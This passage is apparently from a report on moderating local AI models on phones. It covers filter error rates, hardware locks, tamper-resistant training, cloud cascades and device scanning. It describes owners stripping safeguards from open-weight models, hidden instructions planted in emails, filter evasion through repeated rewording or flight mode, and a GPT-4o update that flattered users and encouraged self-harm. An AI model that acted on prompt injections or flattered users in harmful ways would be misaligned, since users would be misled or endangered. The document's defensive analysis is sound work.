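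The flag rate on ordinary instructions is about a thirtieth of the rate on borderline prompts, but the rate on real conversations from WildChat is as high as on the borderline set. Some WildChat prompts may deserve a flag, since people try all sorts of things on a public chatbot, but users also ask about sex, violence and illness for good reasons. A developer therefore can't assume that the low rate will apply, particularly to an offline app that people choose for private questions.

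Even at the lowest rate, the filter would block nearly five harmless prompts for every harmful one it caught. To block no more harmless prompts than harmful ones in this example, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 1,100.

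## Can a filter hold against the owner of the device?

People have a reason to turn off a filter that blocks many harmless prompts, and they often can on their own phones. How much this matters depends on who is using the phone and what they want.

### The people a filter may face

A user who comes across harmful output by accident has no reason to look for gaps in the filter, so ordinary recall figures are a fair guide to how much harm it prevents. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) proposes optional safety layers that users can set, change or turn off. A therapist, for example, could block content that might hurt vulnerable patients.

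Some owners weaken a model's own refusals by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that further training on harmless data made models more willing to help with harmful requests. An owner might do this kind of training to teach a model about cooking, for example. A separate guard model would work as before, but a probe or adapter built for the original chat model might not.

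A child using a managed device may well want to get around the filter but doesn't control the device. A parent or school can use the operating system to stop the child from changing the settings or installing another chat app. The filter then only has to catch prompts worded to evade it, although small guard models often fail at that. It also doesn't cover other devices the child might use, such as a friend's phone.

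An outsider can plant text for the model to read, such as hidden instructions in an email that the user asks it to summarise. The outsider can't change the phone's software, and the owner wants the attack to fail. But the outsider can buy the same phone and test wordings on it for weeks unnoticed. A wording that works there will probably work on every phone with that version of the filter. RSAC's researchers usually got past Apple's filters, so an app shouldn't rely on a filter alone. It can also limit what the model does with text from strangers, for example by asking the user before sending a message.

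An owner who wants to remove the filter controls the hardware, can study the filter offline for as long as it takes, and has no account that a provider could suspend. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes external filters as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. The owner can also run an open-weight model without the filter, and it will work just as well.

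This doesn't take much skill, either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for ordinary users to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. When Sokhansanj asked local models for violent content, most refused, but an altered copy of Qwen3-8B gave explicit instructions for attacks.

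### Locking the model to the device

A company that keeps its weights secret can make its filter much harder to avoid. The simplest way is to have apps use the model through the operating system, as Apple and Microsoft do, so that they never have direct access to the weights or the filter.

This works as long as the operating system is intact. Android's core, the Linux kernel, has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported security flaws (Wu, Chen and colleagues, *FlexServe*, 2026). Someone who takes over the kernel can read or change any app's memory.

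The company can also encrypt the weights, so that a copy of the file is useless without the key. But the phone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls the kernel can then copy them from memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which most apps left their models unprotected and the others encrypted only the files.

Secure boot stops a phone from loading altered system software, such as a modified operating system. As the phone starts, each piece of software checks the signature of the next before running it. Secure boot doesn't help if someone exploits a bug in the genuine operating system after it has started.

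A protected area of the processor can keep the model safe even if an attacker controls the kernel. Arm's TrustZone, a feature of many phone chips, splits the processor into a normal world for the operating system and apps, and a secure world with its own memory. The hardware stops the normal world, including the kernel, from reading that memory. Wang and colleagues' design keeps the encrypted model in ordinary storage. Only the secure world can decrypt the model's key, and it gives the key only to the program that runs the model.

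With remote attestation, the device proves to a distant server what software it is running. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, describe how this would work with a newer Arm design:

1. The phone downloads a verified software image and starts it in a realm, a virtual machine that the ordinary operating system can't look into.
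2. Once the realm is active, the phone's ordinary software can no longer add anything to it.
3. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the company that provides the model.
4. The phone's trusted firmware writes a report on the realm's initial contents and on the firmware itself, and the realm forwards it.
5. The company checks the report and sends the model only if it trusts what the report describes.

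The company can also build in an expiry date or a maximum number of uses, after which the realm shuts down.

All three projects aim to protect models and data, and none tested a safety filter. A developer could apply the same designs to a filter by placing it in the protected area with the model, so that every prompt and answer has to pass through it. If the filter ran in the ordinary app, someone who controlled the kernel could change the app to skip it.

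Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own system, which signs a record of each request and answer so that another device can verify that the approved model wrote the answer. On the phone itself, an attacker can still alter the app to skip this verification or show different text.

### What the locks cost

Running a language model in TrustZone used to be far too slow. On a small Arm board, Wang and colleagues' simplest version took 11.6 seconds to prepare Llama-3-8B and another 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt. The processing took that long because the secure world couldn't use the board's AI accelerator.

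Wang and colleagues let TrustZone's secure and normal worlds share the accelerator and loaded the model in stages. A model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the board can decrypt later layers while it computes earlier ones. Wu and colleagues reduced the time needed to set aside protected memory. TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken blocks of memory, and freeing 8 gigabytes in one block took 6.4 seconds. Their system instead hides scattered pages of memory from the operating system, which took 0.6 seconds.

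| Study | Tested on | Cost compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Arm board, models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters | First token 5.2–28.3% later, generation 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Wu and colleagues | Arm board, models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Generation 3.0% slower on average |
| Abdollahi and colleagues | Simulator, models of up to 1.1 billion parameters | At most 22% more instructions |

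The first-token figures compare the protected model with an unprotected one that also has to load from storage. Against an unprotected model already in memory, Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on short chat prompts, though keeping part of the protected model in memory reduces it. Abdollahi and colleagues had no compatible hardware to test on and warn that their instruction counts are only a rough guide to real speed.

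Speed is therefore no longer a strong argument against protecting a filter. A more serious problem is that all three studies exclude physical attacks, even though the owner has the phone in hand. TrustZone doesn't encrypt the contents of memory, so someone with the right equipment can read them directly from the chips. Few owners could do this, but a single one who succeeded could publish the weights for others to use. The studies also leave out most side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

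Attestation can prove that the approved filter is installed, but not that the filter classifies requests accurately. A politely worded request for something harmful is just as likely to get past a filter that the device's owner can't modify.

### Can training make safeguards hard to remove?

Hardware locks can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download. Researchers have therefore tried to train safeguards into the weights so deeply that retraining can't easily remove them.

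So far, these methods have mostly failed in independent tests. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples or more, but that in outsiders' tests even the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of retraining. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.)

Hossain and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests, on 21 models with up to eight billion parameters. They tried nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most damaging settings of each. To ensure the altered models were still useful, they counted only results in which a model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

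Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B. The ordinary version reached 0.88. A hardening method called TAR lowered this to 0.76, but it had also reduced the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack, so few people would choose that model for everyday use.

Hardening worked better against mild tampering. In a test with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a method called Booster, which the researchers had tuned for this attack, cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such methods may therefore help owners who would otherwise weaken a model's refusals by accident. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher.

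Removing dangerous material from a model's initial training data has held up better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way appeared to withstand a greater amount of harmful retraining than earlier studies had tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than safeguards added after training did. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing this kind of filtering took up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens.

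Ten thousand training steps may still be a low barrier. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack with thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although collecting the training data could be harder. A model that never learned a subject can also answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper.

Data filtering also suits only part of a phone's content policy. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for tendencies such as toxic language. A developer could leave much of virology out of the training data, but a model that knew nothing about doors, locks and theft would be a poor assistant.

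### Who should control a local model?

People who want tighter control point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model. When outside testers found that a 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this for copies of its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that people have already downloaded.

Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, therefore want developers to decide how much access is safe before they publish the weights. They cite the staged release of GLM-5.3, in which selected security partners tested the model first, others then gained access through servers, and the weights were published last. However, their framework is for models near the frontier of AI capability, and they recommend lighter measures for much weaker ones, which presumably include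 most models that fit on a phone.

Another proposal, distributed monitoring, would use the published code, training data and documentation of public projects to give early warning of dangerous ones. Sokhansanj limits it to public projects, arguing that watching what people do on their own computers would be impractical and would violate their rights. Sokhansanj acknowledges that some developers may see even this as surveillance, and so proposes that the open-source community run it. Such monitoring could find an altered model on a public website, but not one that somebody altered at home and never published.

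Opponents of locks mainly worry about lawful use. A lawyer may choose a local model because a client could lose legal privilege if their secrets were put on another company's server. Others want to avoid cloud filters that block legitimate questions about politics or education. If owners couldn't remove a local filter, they would face the same wrongful blocks on their own machines and couldn't correct them. A government could also use the lock to enforce a list of banned subjects.

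Locks can also hold back research and small developers. Tse and colleagues point out that some safety research requires direct access to a model's weights. Casper and colleagues say that tying models to special hardware may be too expensive for developers with few resources. They expect it to improve safety only in niche uses.

The practical objection to locks is that determined users will choose another model. Supporters can reply that extra effort still deters some people, and Casper and colleagues say that practical anti-tampering methods can at best make harmful retraining sufficiently onerous. But once somebody publishes an altered copy, everyone else only has to download it.

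The value of a lock therefore depends mostly on what the locked model can do that freely available ones can't. Tse and colleagues argue that an open release adds little risk if the model's abilities are already easy to get elsewhere. By the same reasoning, locking an ordinary three-billion-parameter chat model adds little safety while similar models are available without a lock. The argument for a lock is much stronger if a model has a dangerous ability that no open model has.

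A locked filter is also easier to justify when the device's owner controls the lock. For example, a parent could use the same protected hardware to keep a filter running on a child's tablet, and switch it off when the child is older.

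## When should moderation stay on the device, and when should it go to the cloud?

Cloud moderation runs the checks on the provider's servers, where the device's owner can't alter the filter. This prevents a determined owner from bypassing moderation only if the chat model also runs on the server. If the model runs on the phone, the owner can change the app so that it never contacts the server.

An app should keep its checks on the device if it has to work offline or if people use it for private matters. Sending prompts to a server is worth the loss of privacy when a mistake could cause serious harm and no guard model that fits on the phone can classify the request accurately enough.

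| | On the device | In the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Prompts can stay on the phone | The provider receives every prompt it checks |
| Delay | Processing time on a slow chip | Network delay plus processing time on a fast chip |
| Cost | The user's battery and memory | Server time for every check |
| Offline use | Yes | No |
| Accuracy | Limited by the size of the guard | Room for large guards and current facts |
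| Repair | When each phone installs the update | From the next request |
| Secrecy of the filter | An attacker can test a copy without limit | The provider can limit and notice repeated attempts |
| Visible patterns | One person's activity, possibly across several apps | Many people's activity within one service |

### Delay, cost and accuracy

A cloud check can be faster than a local one. *Edge-First Language Model Inference* (Jang and Morabito, 2025) reports network delays to services such as ChatGPT of about 48 milliseconds to several hundred, depending on the service and the user's location. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard takes about 430 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, so someone close to the server could have its verdict in half a second. The compressed Llama Guard can take 2.5 seconds on a phone just to start writing. LiteLMGuard is faster than both, at about 135 milliseconds.

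Jang and Morabito also compared costs, using maths questions. A small Nvidia board running Qwen2.5-3B used 0.0017 cents of electricity per answer and got 80% right, while GPT-4 cost 1.65 cents per answer and got 97% right. The comparison leaves out the price of the board, and GPT-4 was an expensive model. *SWARM-LLM* (Dahshan, Mamun and Debnath, 2026) lists a price of $0.88 per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter cloud model. At that price, the same number of tokens would cost about 0.026 cents, roughly a sixtieth of the GPT-4 cost but still 15 times the cost of the board's electricity.

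Moderation costs less than chat because a guard model that gives a short verdict processes mostly input tokens. With a 500-token policy and a 50-token prompt, one check at $0.88 per million tokens costs about 0.05 cents. For a million users who each send 20 prompts a day, cloud checks cost the provider about $9,700 a day, while local checks have no per-prompt cost to the provider.

Paying extra for a server can get a developer much better judgement. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons over a written policy before giving a verdict, caught most of Zhao and colleagues' politely worded harmful requests, while both sizes of Qwen3Guard missed nearly all of them. Renting a server just to run the larger Qwen3Guard would therefore bring little benefit. But gpt-oss-safeguard needs a server, because the weights of its 20-billion-parameter version are about 10 gigabytes at 4 bits.

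Some checks need a record that somebody else holds. A classifier that only analyzed a call's audio, for example, would struggle to tell a bank clerk from a good impostor. Engadget's *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* describes a system in Brazil in which Android checks with partner banks whether an incoming call comes from them, and hangs up if it doesn't. Google reports that this has blocked more than three million fake calls since June.

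### Who can see the pattern?

The operator of a central system can compare many users' requests and search other sources on a scale that no phone could manage alone. In Singapore, a government system scans more than 600,000 websites a day for scams and disrupts about 20,000 malicious ones a month, according to CNA's *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices*.

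A filter on the phone can also follow more of a scam that spans several companies' services. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister responsible for cybersecurity, told a conference that a victim may meet a scammer on social media, move to a messaging app, take a phone call and then pay through a bank. None of those companies sees the whole sequence, but several of the steps take place on the victim's phone, where software can read encrypted messages that the messaging company's servers can't.

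### A cascade, step by step

Suppose a cascade sends only the prompts that a local check flags to a cloud check. The local check has 95% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and the cloud check has 95% and 1%. The app blocks a prompt only if both flag it. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

recall = 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

false positive rate = 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

For 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, the results are:

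| Set-up | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Prompts sent to the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local check only | 95 | 9,990 | 0 |
| Cloud check only | 95 | 999 | 100,000 |
| Cascade | 90 | 100 | 10,085 |

The cascade catches five fewer harmful prompts than the cloud check, but it avoids about 900 of the cloud check's wrongful blocks and keeps nearly 90% of the prompts on the phone. It also cuts the provider's bill from $9,700 a day to about $980.

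The figure of 100 wrongful blocks is probably too low, because the two checks' errors usually aren't independent. A novelist's question about poisons may trigger both checks for the same reason. Suppose the cloud check wrongly flags 9% of the harmless prompts that the local check has flagged and only about 0.1% of the others. Its overall false positive rate is still 1%, but the cascade blocks about 900 harmless prompts instead of 100. *PGuard*'s tests show this pattern in Qwen3Guard, which made far more false alarms on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the kind that a local check would send to the cloud.

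Overlapping errors affect recall much less than they affect the false positive rate. If each check misses five of 100 harmful prompts, the cascade catches 95 when both miss the same five and 90 when they miss entirely different ones. A developer should therefore measure the cloud check's false positive rate on prompts that the local check has already flagged, rather than on a general test set.

These limits assume that the local check catches 95%. If the smallest Qwen3Guard stood in front of gpt-oss-safeguard, the larger guard would receive only 5% of the politely worded requests, so its better recall on them would hardly matter. The developer could lower the local threshold, but that would send more prompts to the cloud. With 99% recall and a 30% false positive rate, the local check would raise the cascade's recall to 94% but send on nearly a third of all prompts.

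### The prompts that leave the phone

Of the 10,085 prompts that the cascade sends to the cloud, 9,990 (99%) are harmless. The safety filter looks for sex, violence, drugs and self-harm, so even these harmless prompts tend to be the ones people would least like to share with the provider.

Sending even a small share of prompts to the cloud can still affect most users. If a person sends 20 harmless prompts a day and the local check has a 10% chance of flagging each one, the probability that at least one leaves the phone that day is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. If the app contacts the moderation server only after a flag, anyone watching the network can tell that the check flagged a prompt, even when the traffic is encrypted.

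The developer also has to decide what happens to a flagged prompt when there is no connection. If the app lets it through, users can bypass the filter by turning on flight mode. If the app blocks it, offline users will have 10% of their harmless prompts blocked, because that is the local check's false positive rate. A larger guard model on the phone could recheck flagged prompts instead, but it would be slower and use more battery.

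### Systems that split the work

SWARM-LLM, a prototype by Dahshan and colleagues, chooses between small local models and a large cloud model. A safety classifier first scores each query. If the score is above a threshold, the query goes to the cloud as long as there is a connection and some budget left. Otherwise the system refuses or gives a safe local answer. The system sorts the remaining queries by how uncertain a local model is about them. It uses one local model to answer easy queries, adds up to two more for a vote on harder ones, and sends the hardest to the cloud.

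In the researchers' tests, about a quarter of queries reached the cloud. The researchers chose the mix of easy, hard and safety-related queries and ran all three local models on one desktop computer, so the share could be very different on real phones. The tests also measured routing rather than moderation, because the cloud model answers queries instead of judging them.

The design also has a privacy problem. The safety check is meant to limit the exposure of sensitive data, but the classifier treats personal information as one of the risks, and the routing rule sends risky queries to the cloud. A query flagged because it contains someone's medical details would therefore leave the device. A router needs separate scores for danger and privacy so that it can keep private queries on the device.

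Chrome sends less data to the cloud by examining web pages on the device first. Since version 137, it has used Gemini Nano on desktop computers to look for signs of a tech support scam, such as code that locks the keyboard. The local model extracts these signals and passes them to Google's Safe Browsing service, which decides whether the page is probably a scam (The Hacker News, *Google Rolls Out On-Device AI Protections to Detect Scams in Chrome*, 2025). Google runs the model sparingly and limits its use of the graphics processor. A chat app could similarly send a guard's category scores instead of the prompt, but a cloud guard then couldn't check the prompt's wording.

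### Removing personal details before sending

An app can replace names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders before it sends a prompt to the cloud. "Daniel Tan at 14 Hill Road takes warfarin. How much would be dangerous?" becomes "[NAME] at [ADDRESS] takes warfarin. How much would be dangerous?" The app keeps the originals on the phone and can put them back into the reply.

The detector has to find every personal detail in a prompt. If it has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it will find all the details in a prompt with five of them only 77% of the time. The remaining text can also identify someone, since an unusual illness and a small town may be enough. The provider can usually also link the prompt to an account or a network address, whatever the text contains.

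Redaction can also remove evidence that a cloud guard needs. A guard that receives "write a post about where [NAME] lives" can't distinguish a request to expose a private person from a request to describe a president's official residence.

### Private cloud computing

A private cloud runs a large model on a server and is designed to keep the company's own staff from seeing the prompt. In Google's version, Private AI Compute, the phone encrypts the request so that only approved software in an isolated part of the server can open it. The servers also use remote attestation, which the previous section described for phones, to prove to one another what software they are running.

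Google's private cloud also filters content. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes how servers called AI Safety Modules check each answer against Google's policies and look for copyrighted material before the answer returns to the phone. A provider can therefore moderate with large models without letting its employees read the conversations.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. The reviewers, Anderson and colleagues, concluded that it protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still choose to expose the data, because it builds the chips and controls the system that authorises the software. In theory, a server could compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but the reviewers judged the best known methods to be many orders of magnitude too slow for a language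 model.

Apple's equivalent is Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the system's requirements, which include keeping no data after a request, giving staff no privileged access to running servers and preventing anyone from targeting a particular user. Apple is extending the system to Google's data centres and has promised to publish all the software for inspection.

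These protections remove some of the reasons to use the cloud. A server that keeps no record of requests can't detect that one account has tried forty wordings of the same question, or that a thousand accounts have asked it. Attackers can also read any filter rules in the published software. The cloud still offers the accuracy of a large guard model, which the company can change quickly.

In October 2026 Google announced an optional mode for its Messages app that splits scam detection between the phone and a private cloud. According to Help Net Security's *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (2026), Gemini models in Private AI Compute assess an unknown sender's intent, while Gemini Nano on the phone checks unfamiliar links using live information from the web. The conversation is more private than the links, but it goes to the cloud because it is harder to interpret.

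### Counting without knowing who

Developers who never see a prompt can still learn how often a filter fires if phones add random noise to their reports. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the basic idea in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Suppose developers want to know how many phones a new rule fired on today. Each phone tosses a virtual coin and reports the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again to choose "yes" or "no" at random.

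A phone on which the rule fired reports "yes" with a probability of 3/4, and any other phone does so with a probability of 1/4. A single "yes" therefore proves little. But if *y* is the share of phones that report "yes", the developer can estimate the true share as

*p* = 2*y* − 0.5

With a million phones and a true share of 1%, about 25.5% report "yes", and the estimate is typically off by about 0.09 percentage points. With a thousand phones, the typical error is 2.8 points, which is too large to detect a 1% share.

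Even a million phones may be too few for early warning. A jailbreak that has reached a thousand of them is on only 0.1% of the phones, barely more than the typical error. The developer also has to know what to count, so the method can show that a known attack is spreading but can't reveal the text of a new one.

Repeated reports gradually remove the protection. If each daily report uses new coin tosses, then over 30 days a phone on which the rule fires every day reports "yes" about 22 times, and a phone on which it never fires does so about 7 times. The developer can easily tell them apart. The app can avoid this by reusing an old random answer or by limiting how often it reports.

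### When a filter reports its user

A filter that only blocks a prompt or shows a warning involves no one but the user. If the same filter reports the prompt to the company, a parent or the police, it becomes a form of surveillance, even though the classifier and its error rates are unchanged. In the cascade example, a local check that reported every prompt it flagged would report 9,990 harmless prompts along with 95 harmful ones, and users who wrote the harmless ones could face an investigation instead of the annoyance of a blocked prompt.

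Apple's 2021 plan is the best-known attempt at reporting from people's own devices. Before a photo went to Apple's online storage, the iPhone would compute a fingerprint designed to survive small changes such as resizing, and compare it with the fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would be able to read the results only after an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then look at the matching photos and report confirmed cases to a US child protection centre. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

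Child protection groups welcomed Apple's plan to scan for child abuse pictures on users' devices, since such pictures can circulate for years after the crime. Security researchers criticized it, and within weeks some of them had extracted the fingerprint program from Apple's software and made unrelated pictures with matching fingerprints. This undermined any estimate of false matches that assumed they would happen only by accident. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), fourteen experts, including Ross Anderson, Susan Landau and Bruce Schneier, argued that scanning on devices searches everyone's private data without suspicion, and that a government could have other material added to the list of pictures to detect. Apple paused the plan after a month and dropped it in December 2022.

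Apple kept another feature from the same announcement, which blurs nude pictures in Messages and warns children about them. Apple had planned to notify the parents of younger children who looked anyway, but dropped this before release after critics pointed out that some children could be in danger from their own parents.

The European Union has argued over the same question since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed that authorities should be able to order messaging services to search for child abuse material. An end-to-end encrypted service can't read messages on its servers, so it would have to scan them on the phone. The European Parliament's position of November 2023 exempted such services. In November 2025 the member states' governments also dropped compulsory scanning from their position. Much of the argument then moved to voluntary scanning, because the governments wanted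 to make permanent a temporary exemption from privacy law that allows it.

The European proposal covers messages between people, not prompts to a local model, but the critics' objection applies to both. Once a phone has software that reads private text and can report it, widening the search takes only a new list or model.

### Singapore's scam detector

In October 2026 Google DeepMind and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, announced a scam detector that only warns users. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Google DeepMind, GovTech developing first-of-its-kind scam detection AI model for Android users*, Google DeepMind promised that the model will read conversations only with the user's consent and will not give the government or Google access to them.

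Google's scam detector works in two stages, both on the phone. According to Clubic's *Google teste une IA capable de démasquer les escrocs*, a light program examines incoming messages, and if it finds a risk, a specialised version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, reads a longer stretch of the conversation. A check on single messages could easily miss a scam in which a fake recruiter chats harmlessly for days before asking for an "application fee".

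GovTech released the detector on 4 November as a test version of an Android app called AntiScam Pango. The app covers WhatsApp, Telegram and SMS, and explains which signs made a conversation look suspicious, according to The Straits Times' *New GovTech-Google DeepMind app flags potential scams by analysing incoming messages* (2026). It doesn't block or delete anything. It has no iPhone version yet because it depends on Android's permission to read incoming notifications. If notifications are its only source, it may be able to read the scammer's messages but not the user's replies.

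Two kinds of data can leave the phone. Pango's *Does anything ever leave my phone?* explains that a user can report a message, and that the app first shows what it will send, including the sender's number. Users can also switch on analytics, which send summaries of scam patterns without the messages. But the person who wrote a reported message hasn't consented and may be innocent.

In 2022 ScamShield, an older Singaporean app, sent the scam texts it detected to the police and the National Crime Prevention Council, and the authorities used them to keep the app up to date (Singapore Police Force, 2022). Pango's developers give up this supply of texts and have to rely on volunteers among its users for new examples, though they also train the model on data from ScamShield.

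Nobody has published detailed figures on how many scams Pango catches or how often it raises a false alarm. The false alarm rate matters for an app that reads every message. At 50 messages a day, even a rate of 0.1% would mean a needless warning about every 20 days, and people who see many needless warnings may stop reading them.

Pango's users also have little reason to evade it, because they install it to catch somebody else. A filter on a chat model instead checks the user's own words, so users would need stronger guarantees that it never reports them. Anyone can confirm that Pango still scans messages in flight mode, but that doesn't prove it will send nothing later. An app that never asks for network access and receives its updates through the app store would be easier to trust.
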